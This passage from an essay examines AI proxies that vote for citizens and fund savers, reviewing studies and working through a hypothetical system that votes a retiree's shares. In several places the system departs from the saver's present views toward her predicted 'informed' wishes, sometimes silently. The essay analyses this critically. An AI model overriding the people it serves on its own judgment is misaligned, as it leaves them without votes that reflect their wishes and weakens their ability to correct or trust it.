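Another group of proposals would give each citizen a personal AI representative. The physicist César Hidalgo has suggested replacing politicians with citizen-trained bots that negotiate laws with one another. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes proxies that learn a person's views and consult that person when unsure. Voters could then handle ballots with hundreds of items, choose among many versions of a policy, and vote far more often than now. The excerpt also suggests proxies for children, animals and future generations.

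These proxies are meant to be delegates, but people have no opinion on most items on such a ballot. A proxy would often have to work out what they would think once they understood the question. On a long enough ballot, it would end up serving idealized wishes even though nobody had decided that it should.

Lazar and Manuali object that proxies treat people's views as fixed and deny them the chance to change their minds by arguing with opponents. They also doubt that millions of agents built on similar models would be as varied as the people they represent, and the near-identical opinions on Habermolt support that doubt. AI Frontiers' excerpt raises some of the same concerns and warns that people who leave democracy to their proxies may forget how to practice it.

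In their 2026 study for Google DeepMind, Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to such proxies. Each of the 746 American participants tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part themselves at 7.6, being represented by an agent at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1.

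The study reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, which matches the results of a questionnaire. But on the 1-to-10 ratings, they closed 0.8 of 1.5 points, a little over half.

Most participants thought their agents had represented them accurately, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. So people seem to value something about participating besides getting their opinions across. Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9, which gives modest support to Lazar and Manuali's point about changing minds.

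Participants rated direct discussion and the agents about equally fair. This is good evidence that people didn't feel cheated, but they could judge only what they could see. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the budget when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. A person whose agent happened to speak first could therefore lose influence without noticing anything unfair.

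The comparison with direct discussion is also biased in the agents' favor, because the participant was the only human taking part. When the researchers asked people how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. The agents argued for what people had told them in a short interview, so no participant had to judge an agent that argued for what they would think if they knew more.

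In an earlier stage of the research, agents for simulated people drafted policies in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. To get some disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more for one priority means less for another. A legislature of proxies could reach consensus just as fast while leaving the real disagreements among citizens unresolved.

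### Whether the losers would accept it

Elections keep the peace partly because the losing side accepts the result, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. In the 2026 experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which every participant lost a simulated decision, presenting other people's views and voices raised willingness to abide by the decision by about 0.34 of a standard deviation. That was half as much as it raised trust in the decision, and the true effect on willingness could be close to zero.

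Some participants had also given an AI a 45-minute interview about their lives and opinions. Ahlstrom-Vij expects long interviews to make voters in a modelled democracy feel heard and therefore accept results they dislike. The interview did make people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation. But it had no reliable effect on their trust in the outcome or their willingness to comply, and the display raised trust less among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so been more upset by losing.

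The experiment presented every defeat as the result of a majority vote, and some participants accepted it for that reason. Others wanted a better explanation. In follow-up conversations, people were happy for AI to collect and summarize opinions, but not to make the final decision on important matters.

The losing side would have to accept more from a model that governs. If Irene's city followed its model, officials would have to tell the 53% who voted no that they had lost. Lazar and Manuali point out that anyone can understand a count of votes, whereas a language model's verdict may vary between runs, and the losers can't rule out bias or tampering. A regression is easier to defend because anyone with the data can repeat it. But none of these experiments tests whether a majority would accept being overruled by a model of its better-informed self.

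### Advice and binding decisions

Most of the objections are much weaker if the estimate only informs the public before it votes.

| Objection | If the estimate only advises | If the estimate decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public hasn't changed its mind | People can read the estimate and keep their view | They must obey a view they don't hold |
| Every vote should count equally | An ordinary count decides | Informed people's answers count for more |
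| Informed people still disagree | The estimate can show how they divide and why | The informed minority loses, and others can't tell which side they would have joined |
| Losers may not accept the result | They lose to other voters | A majority may lose to a model |
| The estimate may be wrong | Critics can attack it before the vote | The error becomes law |

Advice has risks of its own. A city that publishes "57% of informed residents would support the ban" may sway people who never ask where the number came from. If a language model made the estimate, the figure might partly reflect the model's own opinion, as some of the trustees' votes for invented Republicans may have done. Ignoring the advice could also do harm. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, note that earlier research had overlooked how legitimacy might suffer when nobody acts on a mini-public's recommendations.

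Lafont herself supports using informed opinion in nonbinding ways. If a representative panel adopts a minority's view after studying the issue, the minority can use that as independent evidence to challenge the majority, and the wider public has a reason to reconsider. A statistical estimate is weaker evidence, because no real person has changed their mind, but it costs far less. A city could use estimates to find the questions on which information seems to matter most, then convene real panels on those.

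The city could also take a middle course, close to Madison's idea of a senate that delays a decision until people have cooled down. If the estimate contradicted the referendum result, the city could send everyone a short summary of the evidence and hold a second, final vote three months later. The estimate would affect the timetable, but the residents would still decide.

A public could also vote to make a model's results binding. The vote would authorize the model, which a forecast of people's consent cannot do, though a minority would be bound without having agreed, as minorities are under other laws. Any vote to repeal the model would have to be counted in the ordinary way. If repeal votes went through the model too, it could predict that an informed public would keep it, and voters would have no way to remove it.

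## A worked assessment: an AI that votes a saver's shares

Unlike a city's voters, people who save through investment funds usually don't cast their own votes. They own part of every company the fund holds, but the fund's manager votes the shares. Shareholders elect directors, approve executives' pay and decide on one another's proposals, such as asking a company to report its emissions. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), the American fund manager Vanguard voted on 35,871 proposals at 4,016 US companies. It supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals from shareholders that it evaluated at those companies.

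People who own shares directly can vote, but most don't. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, puts turnout at about 30% for individuals and 77% for institutions.

### Who votes now

Some funds let savers pick a voting policy from a menu and then vote each saver's portion accordingly. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). In February, Vanguard (2026) counted 22 million investors who could take part in its scheme. By September, 507,000 were taking part, up from 82,000 in 2025, but they made up only about 2% of those eligible and held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. Weighted by assets, 38% of their selections went to a policy of voting with company boards and 12% to one focused on environmental and social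 goals. BlackRock's clients use a similar option for $923 billion of $3.96 trillion in eligible assets.

Almazora also cites a survey for Vanguard in which 85% of 914 investors said it was important for fund managers to consider their preferences. The gap between that 85% and the 2% who choose a policy is a good reason to look for something easier than choosing from a menu. But people who want a manager to consider their preferences haven't asked anyone to improve those preferences.

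*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes that an AI system learn each saver's views, perhaps through a long interview, and estimate how likely the saver is to support each proposal. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by the size of each saver's investment. Small design choices can change the result. If the system estimates that every saver is 55% likely to favour a proposal, averaging the estimates gives 55% support, while rounding each saver to a yes gives 100%. The paper calls these representatives delegates, which fits the first stage of the plan but not the later stage, in which the system would act on savers' idealized wishes.

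The AI tools already in use serve fund managers, not savers. JPMorgan's asset management business has replaced outside voting advisers in the US with its own platform, Proxy IQ. The platform analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*. In January, Brian Daly of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, welcomed such tools. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported that he also said models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment.

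### An invented system, question by question

This system is hypothetical. It casts 200 votes a year for Leila, a retired nurse with savings in an index fund, and the fund casts the rest under its own policy. The system interviewed her for half an hour when she joined. For each proposal, it predicts how she would vote if asked today and how she would vote after reading the best case on each side. The two predictions agree on 170 proposals. On the other 30, it votes as it predicts she would after reading both cases.

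One of the 30 is about a chief executive's pay. Leila told the interviewer that executives earn too much, so the system predicts that she would reject the package today. But it votes in favour because most of the pay is in shares that he forfeits if the company does badly.

The AI serves Leila's inferred wishes on 170 votes and her idealized wishes on 30. The company should publish what the idealized, informed Leila is assumed to have read, and who chose it.

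**Is the wish still hers?** Nobody knows yet, because the interviewer never asked why she objects to high pay. The forfeited shares might change her mind if she objects because high pay wastes shareholders' money, but not if she thinks nobody should earn 300 times a nurse's salary.

**What is its role?** The AI acts as a delegate on 170 votes and as something closer to a trustee on 30, so the company shouldn't market it as a delegate.

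**Did she authorize it?** She did only if she specifically agreed to the departures. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, from December 2026, lets advisers and clients agree on the scope of voting authority, given full disclosure and informed consent, and notes that this consent can sometimes be implicit. That may satisfy a regulator, but Leila could tick a box beside "AI-assisted voting" without learning that the system may vote against her present views.

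**May it override her?** None of the 30 votes overrides an instruction, because Leila gave none on those proposals. The system departs only from its own guess about what she would say, which is easier to defend than changing Irene's no to a yes. If Leila sends an instruction, the system should follow it.

The company has to show that the AI is accurate on the 30 departures. It has reason to check whether these departures lean towards the model's own opinions, given the tests Fulay and colleagues ran with invented voters.

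The AI is accountable to the saver only if she sees where its votes depart from her expressed wishes. SEC chairman Paul Atkins says that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use outside voting advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager who used an AI would presumably remain responsible too, though *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* considers the law on AI votes uncertain.

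Using the AI across the whole fund changes less than using it across a city would. Votes in the fund are already weighted by money, so a saver with $200,000 counts a hundred times as much as one with $2,000, and the argument from equal standing has little force. But one model's mistake could affect half a million savers at once.

### What an audit can show

Suppose the company draws ten of the 30 departures at random and shows Leila the proposal, the vote and the reason. She endorses seven. To see how much this proves, a statistician looks for the endorsement rates that could plausibly have produced it. The lower limit is the rate p at which seven or more endorsements would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

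P(7 or more out of 10) = 120p⁷(1 − p)³ + 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.35. The upper limit is about 0.93, the value of p at which seven or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Departures reviewed | Endorsed | Share endorsed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
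| 30 | 20 | 67% | 47% to 83% |
| 30 | 21 | 70% | 51% to 85% |

Leila could therefore endorse seven out of ten departures even if she would usually reject the system's departures. If she reviews all 30 and endorses 21, the lower end of the interval is just above one half, but if she endorses only 20, it is not.

Once Leila has reviewed all 30 votes, she knows for certain that she accepted 21 and rejected nine this year. The interval is then a forecast for later years, and holds only if the model, the kinds of proposal and Leila herself stay much the same. After the ten-vote review, this year's total is also uncertain. At the same 95% level, she might endorse anywhere from 13 to 27 of the 30.

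The intervals are also valid only if each review is independent of the others. If 20 of the departures concern executive pay, Leila is answering nearly the same question 20 times, and the intervals should be wider. She may also endorse votes because the system explains them persuasively, so the company should give her the opposing case too.

The other 170 votes need a separate sample. If the system predicts Leila's present views correctly 80% of the time, about 34 of those votes go against what she would have said. These accidental departures would outnumber the deliberate ones and would not appear in a list of them.

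If every vote had equal stakes, making 21 good departures and nine bad ones was better than making none. But the review took Leila perhaps five minutes a vote, or two and a half hours in all. If she had spent those hours before the votes, the system could have got all 30 right by her own informed standard.

This wouldn't work at the scale of a large fund manager. A system that departed from Leila's views on 15% of Vanguard's 35,871 US proposals would do so about 5,400 times, and reviewing those departures would take her some 450 hours. The company could instead ask 1,000 randomly chosen savers to review one departure each from their own views. If 700 endorsed the departure they reviewed, the 95% interval would be about 67% to 73%. That would be strong evidence about savers on average, but Leila might still reject most of the departures from her own views.

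### Three versions of the system

The company could run the same model, with the same 30 disagreements, in three ways.

| Version | Verdict | The fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| It departs silently | Guardianship | Leila asked in plain words for departures without notices |
| It announces each departure and she can veto it | Representation | She doesn't open the notices |
| It departs only on topics she listed in advance | Representation | The company filled in the list |

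The silent version may serve Leila well, and it is close to what most savers already have. Clients with more than three quarters of BlackRock's public equity assets leave voting to the firm's own policies, according to BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight*. But a manager who votes by a published policy doesn't claim that the votes express Leila's informed opinion. The company could run the silent version honestly by dropping that claim and saying that it votes in her interest. If she had asked for silent departures, she would know about them and could look up the votes or leave, so the system would represent her on terms she chose.

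Announcing departures lets Leila overrule them, provided she responds. Real programmes for individual shareholders have similar safeguards. Exxon Mobil, for example, lets them give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features on which SEC staff based their decision, including an annual reminder and the right to override the instruction before a meeting. An Exxon shareholder who ignores the reminders still gets the votes they asked for, whereas if Leila ignores her notices, she gets votes that the system expects her to disagree with today. Her system, like Irene's, should therefore treat silence as a veto.

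For the third version, suppose Leila lists executive pay and mergers, which cover 12 of the 30 departures. On the other 18, the system votes as it predicts she would today. She has then decided for herself where she wants a better-informed vote. If the company sent her the list with every box already ticked, the company made that decision, and the system is again acting as her guardian.

The topics also need clear boundaries. A proposal to tie a chief executive's bonus to emissions could count as pay, which Leila listed, or as climate, which she didn't. Exxon's programme uses categories that are easier to check. According to Dechert (2025), shareholders can apply their instruction to all matters, or to all except contested board elections and major deals that need their approval. Some fund managers' tools return "For", "Against" or "Refer", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate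 Governance's *AI and the Future of Proxy Research*. Leila's system could likewise refer unclear cases, such as the bonus proposal, to her.

The best design probably combines the last two versions. Leila would get 12 notices a year, all on subjects she picked. She is more likely to read those than 30 notices on all subjects.

An arrangement like this may be feasible for people who own shares directly. Hunter reports that one activist investor called the programmes that follow the board "blatantly one-sided" and wanted standing instructions based on shareholders' own priorities. In October 2026, SEC staff said companies need not offer alternatives to following the board, but a programme could, with some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. An AI representative might serve as that third party, though the staff weren't addressing idealized wishes.

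### If Leila can no longer be consulted

Suppose Leila develops dementia and can no longer understand a notice. The AI could keep voting her shares for years. Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) points out that New Jersey, where Exxon is incorporated, allows standing voting instructions that never expire. Unless somebody intervenes, such an instruction could stay in force after a shareholder loses the ability to cancel it.

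The silent version remains guardianship. The version with a veto also becomes guardianship if notices keep going to someone who can't understand them, so the system should stop making departures. The list of topics is more defensible because Leila made it while she could still decide. The system can reasonably keep following it until the next yearly renewal, but it can't renew its own permission.

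After that, the notices and the veto should go to whoever has legal authority over her investments, perhaps her son. The system can show him the interview and her past reviews. The nine departures she rejected may be the most useful to him, because they show where she heard the argument for an informed vote and still said no. He then makes the decisions and is responsible for them.

If there is no such person, share voting offers a fallback that Irene's cooperative lacks. In *mirror voting*, a fund votes its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. The SEC's guidance allows this where adviser and client have agreed to it. If the other shareholders split 60 to 40, the fund votes a holding of 1,000 shares 600 to 400, which leaves the percentages unchanged. An AI that votes Leila's shares this way makes no claim about what she wants or would want.

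She might prefer that the system keep voting as an informed Leila would, for example on executive pay and for no more than five years. If she writes that down while she is well, those votes still represent her after she has forgotten the form. So the company should ask her to choose a fallback when she lists her topics.
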